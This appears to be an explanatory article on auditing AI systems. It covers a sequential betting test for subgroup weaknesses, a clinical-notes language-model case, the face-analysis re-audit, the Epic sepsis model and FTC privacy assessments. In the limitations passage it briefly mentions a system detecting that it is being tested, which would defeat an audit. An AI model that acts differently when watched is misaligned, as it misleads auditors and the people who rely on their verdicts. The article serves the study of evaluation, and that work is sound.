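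To decide whether the system passes, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that the system reads signs well enough even in the groups the auditor suspects most. Zhou and colleagues prove that no such test can be useful until the auditor has finished a search whose length was set in advance, because the auditor might still find a failure. After that, the system passes if the money from this bet reaches £20.

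One test of the method used a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the pass mark set at 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. It needed fewer notes to detect the failure than every other approach except one that was given some of the weak categories in advance. In some experiments, about 20 observations were enough.

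A pass still depends on how well the auditor searched for weaknesses. In simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a real weakness, because they rarely looked where the weakness was. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass can establish robustness across all the groups only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group. They leave open how to measure whether a real auditor's strategy meets this condition, and they tested only automated auditors. The method also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, so a pass offers no protection if the mix later changes. A pass is also no help if the system detects that it is being tested.

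### Do audits reduce failures?

An audit published in 2018 found that face-analysis programs from three companies misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The difference suggests that public criticism led to the improvements, but both audits used the same photographs, so the programs may have improved more on the test than in ordinary use.

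The sepsis model also improved after outside researchers criticised it, though Epic might have improved it anyway. The second version addressed earlier concerns about its methods and outperformed the first in all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a weak system can stay in use after a critical evaluation.

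Chris Hoofnagle found that success in the privacy assessments the Federal Trade Commission ordered had little to do with good privacy practices, according to the German Marshall Fund. Those assessments were less rigorous than audits, so his finding doesn't show that audits fail too.

None of these cases can separate the effect of an audit from everything else that changed at the same time. A stronger study would audit a random selection from a large group of similar products, then compare how often the audited and unaudited products failed in use over the following year. Counting failures found during the audits wouldn't be enough, because the audited products would look worse simply from having been examined.
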